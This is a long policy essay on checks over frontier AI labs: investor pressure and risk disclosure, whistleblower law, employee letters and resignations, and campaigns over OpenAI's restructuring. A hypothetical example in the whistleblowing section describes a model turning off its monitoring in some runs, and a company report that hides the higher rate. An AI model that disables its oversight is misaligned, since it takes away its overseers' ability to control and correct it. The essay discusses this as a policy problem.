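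People on the other side want guardians to be hard to remove, because investors will want to remove them when doing their job costs investors money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk a bad owner for a public forum, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. The directors of a PBC can refuse such an offer. For similar reasons, Not For Private Gain objected to letting OpenAI's other shareholders remove even a third of the board.

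The disagreement depends on who would bear the loss from a mistake. When Ben & Jerry's directors misjudged a boycott, most of the cost fell on Unilever's shareholders, so it seems fair for shareholders to have some say. If a lab releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the people killed will not be shareholders. Giving investors a vote does not protect those people, and it may harm them if the investors gain from the release.

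Fried and Reiter are right, though, that guardians who answer to nobody can do harm, even with good intentions. Public supervision could address this without an investor vote. OpenAI's Foundation already answers to two attorneys general, who can enforce its directors' duties and don't profit from OpenAI's sales. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable public supervisor. A lawmaker who wanted to keep the trust strong could give them one, and Anthropic's investors could reasonably support that, since it would also protect investors from reckless trustees.

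### Using money and disclosure before a vote

Investors have the most influence before they invest, because votes count for so little at these companies. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, tried to use this influence in 2026. On October 21 it wrote to Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, three of the banks selling Anthropic's shares, urging them to postpone the offering. On November 10 it urged prospective investors to be cautious. The group's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists its concerns about such offerings in general, including weak governance and AI labs' difficulty in making an operating profit.

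The banks went ahead with the offering nine days after the second letter, at $83 a share. A letter from one group was unlikely to stop an offering that so many others wanted to join. A pension fund that shares these concerns could make its order conditional on a published answer about revenue targets, or agree with other funds on two or three terms that all of them would require. This works only if the funds ask together and early, because a company with more buyers than shares can ignore any one of them.

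On November 30, SOC Investment Group announced proposals for the 2027 shareholder meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. SOC wants each company to disclose the revenue from its AI products and the revenue it would need to earn a competitive return on its spending. Shareholders tend to prefer proposals like these, which request specific facts and leave decisions to the board. Although the proposals are about money, not safety, the answers might show how much pressure a company is under to release products quickly.

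Investors could ask companies for much better disclosure of AI risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. The researchers estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledge none, give or take about eight percentage points.

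Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Almost no company of any kind mentioned dangerous capabilities or the pressure to race ahead of competitors, although experts in a companion survey ranked both among the most severe risks. Companies' lawyers may know how to write about discrimination because it is already illegal and has led to lawsuits.

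Whether a company mentions a risk does not show whether it manages that risk. The sample was also based on stock market values in December 2025, so it leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, which were private and write a lot about misalignment. The findings therefore describe large listed companies such as Alphabet better than specialist labs.

Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks and to state which measures address each one. They cite some encouraging evidence from climate policy. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. AI risk is harder to measure than carbon dioxide, so a similar rule would probably do less at first. But some figures are easy to count, and an investor could ask a lab for these every year:

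- how many releases or training runs it delayed for safety reasons, and for how long
- how many times it lost control of an agent, with a definition that stays the same from year to year
- which contracts would cost it money or funding if it delayed a model
- how many outside evaluators asked for access that it refused

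## What employees can do

A frontier lab's staff already know much of what investors, evaluators and regulators are trying to find out, such as which tests the lab skipped and who objected. An employee who thinks the lab is making a dangerous mistake can raise the concern inside the company, report it to an authority, act with colleagues, speak publicly or resign. American law mainly protects the first two.

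### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing. The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because nothing was wrong or because of a contract.

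After Vox published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI withdrew them and released most former employees from their promises. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but a threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories came from legal conduct. They asked AI companies to accept four principles, which California's SB 53 later adopted in part.

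| What the signatories asked for | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no loss of vested equity for such criticism | A ban on contracts that stop certain employees from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Public criticism is outside the ban |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization | An anonymous internal channel at large developers, with quarterly reports to the board |
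| A culture of open criticism, in which staff may speak publicly if they protect trade secrets | Nothing |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No explicit protection |

### Raising a concern inside the company

Employees who object internally can get results faster than any outsider. If an OpenAI engineer had persuaded the company to stop its cybersecurity tests in June 2026, the attack on Hugging Face might not have happened.

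SB 53 requires large frontier developers to set up a "reasonable" internal process for anonymous reports. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to the board, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An employee who hears nothing for two months can report the missed updates too.

SB 53 doesn't define "reasonable". A company could send the reports to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, not the employee. It may also try to work out who made a report, which is easy if only five people saw the test results in question. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to win a retaliation case. Someone who reports a hunch in good faith could therefore lose their anonymity, then their job, and have no claim under the law.

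Companies' own policies can fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, forbids retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline and confirms that employees may go to government agencies. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading AI companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had made some similar promises in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy and ruled out non-disparagement clauses that would stop people from raising safety concerns. Both companies revise their policies, so employees should read the current one before they need it, and check who receives reports and whether contractors can make them.

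The main risk of objecting internally is to the employee's career, and retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said that her objections were unrelated to the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right. Dated, written objections from before the dispute began would help an employee in that position.

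Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs keep such a record for every important decision. Someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision would challenge it beforehand, and the lab would record whether it accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. The lab would keep critics' names confidential, but not the name of whoever overrode them. The researchers compare this protection for critics to a Toyota rule that lets any worker stop the production line and forbids punishing them for it.

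### Reporting to an authority

Unlike California's attorney general, a worried employee can't demand documents or sue. How much protection the employee has depends on their job and what they report.

Any employee with a California employment contract can report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. Since SB 53 took effect, such violations have included a developer's failure to follow its safety framework or to report a critical safety incident.

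A smaller group, which SB 53 calls "covered employees", can also report dangers that don't involve breaking the law. These employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, and perhaps anyone with some responsibility for information security, but a court may have to decide.

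When a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects covered employees who report it only if it could cause more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, the threshold for catastrophic risk. The danger must also come from a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. If a human criminal directs the model in a cyberattack, SB 53 doesn't cover the risk, however large. An employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face would probably have had no protection for warning the state, because the likely damage was far below the threshold.

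If a company retaliates, the employee can sue for damages and ask for a court order. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove that it would have done the same without the report. An employee who wins can also recover attorney's fees, according to the California Legislature. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, about what Anthropic earned every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026.

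Contractors have no such protection in California, although labs often hire them to attack models in search of flaws. Outside evaluators don't have it either, so SB 53 would not help an evaluator embedded in a lab if the lab removed them for talking to the attorney general.

#### Protection outside California

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers contractors as well as employees, and both can report a substantial danger to public health or safety even if it breaks no law and threatens only one person. New York's legislators left whistleblower protections out of the RAISE Act, but a tester in New York may still be better protected than one doing the same job in San Francisco.

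In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if the danger is imminent. But it doesn't cover a risk that breaks no EU law, and an engineer employed in California probably couldn't use it to get their job back. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where British law protects workers who tell their employer or a suitable regulator about a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if it breaks no law.

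The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector workers who report such dangers. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, even if it involves no catastrophe or breach of law. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double the lost pay, but the bill had not moved beyond a Senate committee by June 2026.

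That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, now including contractors, as an amendment to the defense bill. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so this gave the protections a better chance of a vote. They apply only if the proposal has become law, which an employee can check before relying on them.

#### Example: a misleading risk assessment

Suppose a tester at a large frontier developer measures how often a new model turns off its monitoring when it isn't supposed to. The model does so in 2 of 400 runs (0.5%) on short tasks and 9 of 60 runs (15%) on tasks that take several hours. The company's draft risk assessment reports only the 0.5% figure and concludes that the model "very rarely" evades control. No law sets a maximum rate, so the tester sees no clear violation.

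SB 53 does, however, ban large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company publishes the assessment, the statement itself may be a violation, and any employee may report it. The tester could proceed like this:

1. Write to the person who can correct the draft. Quote the sentence, give both results and suggest new wording, for example "0.5% on short tasks and 15% on long ones". Nothing misleading is public yet, so legal protection at this stage is less certain. It may depend on whether the tester is a covered employee and can reasonably describe the danger as catastrophic.
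2. If nothing changes, use the anonymous channel, so that the board hears about the problem. Few people have seen the results for long tasks, so the tester should assume that the company can guess who sent the report.
3. If the company publishes the sentence unchanged, talk to a lawyer and then report it to the attorney general. The lawyer should advise on which documents the tester may copy, because taking confidential files can give the company a separate reason to dismiss someone.

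The company could answer that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, perhaps because it thought the long test was faulty. The first step therefore matters even if it fails, because a company that received the 15% figure in writing and ignored it will have more trouble showing good faith than one that replied with a technical reason.

If the tester were a contractor, they could lose the contract for making the same report to the attorney general and would have no remedy under SB 53. Their safest option might be to give the results to an employee willing to report them.

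#### Do insiders find wrongdoing, and do rewards help?

The best-known evidence comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%).

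Money seemed to make a large difference. Under the federal False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. The government pays for much of American health care, so these rewards are often available in that industry. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries, though other differences between the industries may explain part of the gap.

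In 82% of the cases where the whistleblowing employee's name was known, the employee said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost much of their former role.

These results suggest that insiders at AI labs would notice problems that auditors miss, but a warning about a dangerous model is harder to verify than an accusation of fraud. Fraud is illegal and leaves false accounts as evidence, and a court can eventually establish who was right. The warning is a forecast, so if nothing goes wrong, the employee may have been mistaken or the company may have been lucky. The study also includes only frauds that someone discovered, so it can't show how many employees knew about a fraud and said nothing.

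Rewards would also be harder to fund, since a dangerous test usually involves no stolen money to recover and share with the whistleblower. SB 53 offers no reward, and even 30% of its maximum fine would be only $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo put at risk. A larger reward from public funds might persuade more people to come forward, but it would also attract weak claims for officials to sort out. Securities law is a partial alternative, because the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An employee could therefore earn a reward for reporting a false statement made to a lab's investors, but not for reporting the same statement made only to the public.

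### Acting with colleagues

A company can dismiss one critic far more easily than half of its researchers. Federal labor law protects many private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, but it excludes managers and may not cover protests about risks to the public.

The largest joint action of 2026 was "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed when it appeared on July 28. They warned that AI research might soon speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many signatories don't want a pause but want the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than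 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. In June, Anthropic had already become the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement was therefore more a joint request by staff and management than a staff revolt.

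Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, or 24%, withheld their names, according to the copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some may have just wanted to avoid attention online. But if a quarter of signatories stayed anonymous when their employers largely agreed with them, employees are presumably even less willing to sign their names to a complaint about their own company.

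According to a count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed the open letter. By contrast, more than 90% of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit in 2023, which protected Altman from the board that was supposed to supervise him. So although employees can stop a reckless manager, they can also prevent the board from removing one.

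Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the 2026 statement for playing down the danger, since phrases like "emerging risks" can mean anything from a minor hack to human extinction. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile because it let people with different views sign. The vague wording probably did attract more signatures, but such wording also makes it easy for an employer to endorse a statement without changing anything.

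In September, Amodei called for a slowdown and the heads of rival labs backed him. The lead sponsors of the three state frontier AI laws also urged the labs to coordinate, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The employees' statement may have helped, but OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack only a week earlier, and the attack alone might have had the same effect. The signatories' actual request depends on the US government, whose president opposes robust regulation.

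A request that would cost the employer money is a better test of employees' power. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure for looser limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. Unlike their predecessors in 2023, the signatories had not threatened to leave.

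### Speaking publicly

SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect an employee who goes to the press or posts online, even if the danger is imminent. In practice, the employee's risk depends largely on whether they share an opinion or confidential information.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, criticized the AI industry under their own names in September 2026 while still working for the company. Hubinger wrote that he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Neither revealed an obvious trade secret.

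OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers that autumn for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). It is unclear from the reports whether the researchers leaked anything, or whether any leak concerned a danger to the public. Either way, the dismissals will probably make other employees more careful about sharing information.

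Warnings like Hubinger's can attract attention and show legislators what experts inside the labs believe, but they are less useful for enforcement. A prosecutor can do much more with the date on which a named manager ignored an alert than with a 10% estimate. Reporting that kind of detail to the attorney general is safer than making it public and more likely to lead to action.

### Resigning

An employee who resigns can speak more freely, though confidentiality agreements usually remain in force. They can lose salary, unvested shares and access to the inside information that made their warning valuable. Within months, they may know little about the lab's latest models.

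Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post that drew more than 115 million views, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. He could therefore say he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

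Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was warning about what competition would lead the company to do. His resignation is therefore good evidence of how one well-placed researcher saw the future, but weak evidence of misconduct at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his appeal to other researchers to use the moment "to call for different conditions".

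A month later, David Robinson made a more specific criticism. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken". He argued that the company's approach of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards guarantees regular failures, which get bigger as models become more capable. He wanted AI labs to work with the rigor of nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

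OpenAI's reply doesn't really answer Robinson, because a company can improve its safeguards after every failure and still have larger failures. But OpenAI had paused some of its training that summer, which is hard to reconcile with a culture that never slows down. Regulators could learn more from Robinson's experience of particular launches than from his general verdict. They could ask him, for example, which launches he had wanted to delay.

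#### Leaving or staying

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he describes playing down colleagues' warnings for years because he loved his work and needed to believe it was harmless. He told himself that others would fix the problems in time. Lab employees have the same reasons to fool themselves, and they often also hold shares worth several million dollars.

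Hubinger has stayed. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as believing that Anthropic "is trying its best", although it has no plan yet to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and isn't clearly on track to get one. The usual argument for staying is that if the most careful people left, the lab would carry on and less careful people would replace them.

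OpenAI's history partly supports this argument. The company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both leaders left, and its AGI Readiness team that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, The Next Web reported. But the departures may not have caused the decline. Jan Leike, one of the Superalignment leaders, wrote when he left that safety had already "taken a backseat to shiny products". If he was right, staying might only have preserved a weak team and made OpenAI look more careful than it was.

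The disagreement is mostly about whether safety staff change what a lab does, which an employee can check more easily than the public can. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting the decisions that changed after a challenge, and employees could keep the same count for their own objections. Someone who got two risky tests redesigned last year has a good reason to stay. But if an employee has raised six serious objections and nothing changed, they are probably giving the lab little besides a reputation for safety, and could do more elsewhere.

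Employees who leave a lab can stay in the field, unlike Coxon, who said he would leave it. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and planned to join METR, where he could use what he knew to evaluate AI companies from outside (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). Evaluators need people who know where to look, but recruits from the labs will add to METR's already close ties to lab staff.

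Employees who decide to leave should report specific problems internally or to an authority before leaving, while they can still see how the company responds. They should have their own lawyer read any exit agreement before they sign it, and check what happens to their vested shares if they refuse to sign.

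## What the public and campaign groups can do

OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but almost no one can sue the company for neglecting that mission. California's *Corporations Code section 5142* lists who may sue when a charity's directors misuse its assets: the charity itself, its members, officers and directors, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and the attorney general. Anyone else needs the attorney general's permission, called "relator status". Delaware law, which might apply instead, also relies mainly on the attorney general.

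If anyone could sue a charity, it might spend most of its money on lawyers. But limiting who can sue leaves enforcement to a few officials who have many other duties. California's Supreme Court acknowledged this problem in *Turner v. Victoria*, where Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) wrote that a director who sues her colleagues can continue the case even if they vote her off the board, because the attorney general can't do all the enforcing alone. A campaign may therefore gain more from the support of one dissenting director than from thousands of signatures.

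People without a right to enforce the mission still have other options:

- **Document** what the company promised and what it did, with dates and copies.
- **Petition** an official who has the power to act, and ask for something specific.
- **Complain** under an existing law, as the Midas Project did when it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.
- **Sue** over their own injuries. By March 2026 at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group.
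- **Vote, and choose products**, with the labs' conduct in mind.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

Fortune (2026) reported that in late 2024 investors gave OpenAI $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt if the company didn't restructure. That December, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit funded work in health care, education and science.

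Two coalitions with different aims opposed the plan. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, EyesOnOpenAI, which grew to more than 60 Californian groups, wanted the charity's assets valued and moved to a new, fully independent nonprofit that could also monitor the company. It modeled this proposal on the conversion of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that became a for-profit company in the 1990s. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* made a similar argument from the history of health care conversions.

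The other coalition, Not For Private Gain, wanted the existing nonprofit to stay in charge. It brought together lawyers, AI researchers, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees. In an April 2025 open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI was only one way to pursue it. It also argued that no amount of money could compensate the charity for losing control of a leading AI company.

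Much of the letter's evidence came from OpenAI itself. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that nonprofit control, a cap on profits and three other safeguards kept OpenAI focused on its mission. The coalition urged the attorneys general to ask why those safeguards had become obstacles by 2024, and to stop the restructuring. The letter is a good model for a petition because it went to the two officials who could act, relied on a duty they already enforced and quoted statements that OpenAI could not easily disown.

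On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), who both signed the letter, warned in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that the power to appoint directors was not enough, because Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation favor profit over the company's purpose. They wanted the company's charter to put the mission first.

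The table uses Not For Private Gain's November 2025 assessment to compare OpenAI's old structure, its December 2024 plan and the final result. It includes the old structure because the result looks much better compared with the plan than with what OpenAI already had.

| | Structure until 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | Managed the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
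| Safety authority | Part of its general control | None | Approval rights over safety and security decisions, including the power to halt a release |
| Mission ahead of profit | Always | Never | On safety and security only |
| Foundation's stake | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |
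| Control of AGI once built | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | No special right |

The range for the December plan depends on OpenAI's valuation. Thirty billion dollars was 19% of the $157 billion at which investors valued the company in October 2024, but 9% of the $340 billion valuation reported a few months later.

The charity's share of ordinary profits rose from 2% to 26%, but in exchange it gave up its right to every dollar above the profit cap. If an early investor put in $10 million at the highest cap, the charity would have received everything beyond the first $1 billion. The trade is good for the charity if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, and probably bad if AGI creates the almost unlimited wealth that OpenAI's leaders have described. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the old caps or the new warrant for outsiders to work out how much it would have to earn before the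 charity would have been better off under the old terms.

### How much the campaign changed

In a press release for EyesOnOpenAI, Economic Security Project called the coalition "one of the driving forces" behind California's investigation and OpenAI's change of plan. The claim about the investigation is doubtful because the year-and-a-half investigation that the California Attorney General's Office described in October 2025 must have started in spring 2024, months before the coalition began lobbying. Public Citizen, a consumer organization, may have a better claim, since it wrote to the office when a conversion had only been reported as a possibility.

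In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) credited both campaigners and officials, attributing the decision to "consultation with civic leaders" and talks with the two attorneys general. A company has reasons to flatter its regulator, so this is only modest evidence of their influence. The reversal also came within weeks of the open letter, but the attorneys general were already negotiating with OpenAI.

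The terms of the deal are better evidence of whether the letters had an effect. OpenAI's plan in May gave the nonprofit power over appointments but did not require the company's directors to put the mission first. Campaigners asked for the company's charter to include that duty, and in October it did, but only for safety and security. The attorneys general also made the company adopt the promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with a safer project close to AGI, which the April letter had listed among the safeguards at risk. State lawyers could have thought of both terms themselves, but the overlap is what one would expect if they had read the letters carefully.

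Campaigners also lost a lot. The profit caps are gone, mostly the same people still sit on both boards, and no independent charity took over the assets. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told LAist.

OpenAI also faced other pressures. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had fallen out with Altman, was suing the company, and in February 2025 he led an unsolicited bid of about $97 billion. The bid made it hard to argue that a $30 billion stake was fair compensation for the nonprofit. The terms of the 2024 investment also gave OpenAI a reason to settle with the states quickly. The campaign probably influenced what the attorneys general asked for and made it harder for them to approve the original plan quietly. But it could have achieved very little without the attorneys general, who could have extracted concessions on their own.

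### The OpenAI Files and the advisory commission

Two more attempts to influence the restructuring came after OpenAI's reversal, so neither can have caused it. On June 18, 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, a collection of evidence about the company's leadership, safety record and conflicts of interest. It drew on more than 200 sources, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The groups recommended keeping the profit caps, putting the mission first and setting up strong oversight of OpenAI's past commitments. The October deal did not keep the profit caps, and it partly met the other two recommendations.

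Much of the material in the OpenAI Files had already appeared in the press, as Nolan (2025) pointed out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. But the collection lets an official or journalist find in an afternoon what would otherwise take weeks to gather. The groups' press release accuses Altman of having "repeatedly lied" to board members, which is a stronger claim than much of the evidence about him supports, so anyone using the Files should cite the original documents.

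OpenAI began its own consultation in April 2025 by convening a commission to advise on its philanthropy. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors, led the commission, and its members included the labor organizer Dolores Huerta. They toured Californian communities and talked to senior engineers, but chose not to deal with Altman at all, to protect their independence.

In July they went beyond philanthropy and recommended that a nonprofit continue to control OpenAI, because the technology was "too consequential" for a corporation alone, Newsday reported. They also wanted ordinary people to help govern the nonprofit and its leader to be required to be human.

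The commission's recommendations did not bind OpenAI. In its reply, the board thanked the commission and promised to keep "listening, learning, and building in partnership", but did not accept or reject any particular recommendation. It had already agreed to nonprofit control two months earlier. The proposal for public participation would have been a real change, but there is little sign so far that OpenAI has adopted it. The two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 were finance executives.

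Campaigners can still use a commission like this by quoting its findings back to the company that chose its members. People invited to join one could ask for commitments before they accept, such as a promise that the board will answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by building a for-profit business. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. Musk wanted Altman removed from the board and any damages paid to OpenAI's charity.

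Musk had asked California's attorney general to join the case. The office declined in April 2025 because he hadn't shown that this would serve the public interest, and it worried that he wanted OpenAI's charitable resources for himself, according to PYMNTS.

The trial lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

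Musk had three years to sue. He said he only understood what had happened in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, but OpenAI had set up its for-profit business in 2019 and had spent his donations long before he sued. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, as Fortune (2026) noted. They also did not rule on the defense that Musk's own conduct should bar his claims. The verdict therefore does not establish that the restructuring was lawful or that OpenAI stole a charity. Musk said he would appeal.

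#### What the trial made public

A lawsuit can add a great deal to the public record even when the plaintiff loses, as Elon Musk did against OpenAI. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Brockman revealed his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. According to trial evidence, Altman held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies that have made large deals with OpenAI, such as Helion and the chipmaker Cerebras. Former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley testified about dismissing Altman in 2023, and the chair of the Safety and Security Committee described the committee's requests to delay models. The court also saw messages from 2015 in which Musk told Altman that governance was "critical" and Altman promised a nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus".

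The campaign group EyesOnOpenAI used these disclosures when it asked California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI's contract with Cerebras (Russell, *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*). A House of Representatives committee opened an inquiry into Altman's business dealings, and ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to look at them before OpenAI's stock-market listing.

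#### Private lawsuits as a check

Few people could bring a case like Musk's. His large donations gave him a plausible claim to be in court, and he could afford years of litigation. He also owned a competing AI company, so OpenAI could present the case as an attack by a rival, and the judge called the trial "a gigantic irony".

A private plaintiff also has little control over what the court examines. Each side accused the other of neglecting AI safety, but Gonzalez Rogers kept most of that evidence out and did not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. The case was about a charitable trust, and she expected any trial about AI harming humanity to be a different case.

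An attorney general has more authority than a private plaintiff and more time to sue. *CA Gov't Code Section 12596* gives the office ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so the state could still have sued when Musk was too late. Passing on documents from somebody else's lawsuit costs a campaign group much less than starting its own. Injured people are in a stronger position than donors, because a family suing over a child's death doesn't have to prove anything about OpenAI's mission.

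### Monitoring a deal after it is signed

The *OpenAI Report Card*, the critics' scorecard on the 2025 deal, names no authors, but it mentions a letter its writers sent to California's attorney general in May 2026, the same month the EyesOnOpenAI coalition made its request about Cerebras. The coalition therefore probably published the scorecard. If so, the deal was graded by a group that had opposed it from the start.

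The *OpenAI Report Card* divides OpenAI's duties into subjects and gives each a verdict with links to evidence. For example, it judges that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements" for nonprofit control but "not the intent". The introduction doesn't give a scale or a rule for turning evidence into a grade. It also states the conclusion in advance, saying it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit.

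A reader can identify a documented breach in a scorecard like this by finding a clause that required something by a certain date and a record showing that it didn't happen. The company's motive doesn't matter. For instance, if OpenAI published no annual report by the deadline around the end of October 2026, it broke the agreement even if it was only disorganized. A judgment of intent, by contrast, depends on why the company did something that the agreement may well allow. The table applies this test to five claims.

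| Claim in the *OpenAI Report Card* | What the record shows | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Only two of the Foundation's eleven directors are not on the company's board | True, and the agreement requires no more | Fact, but no breach |
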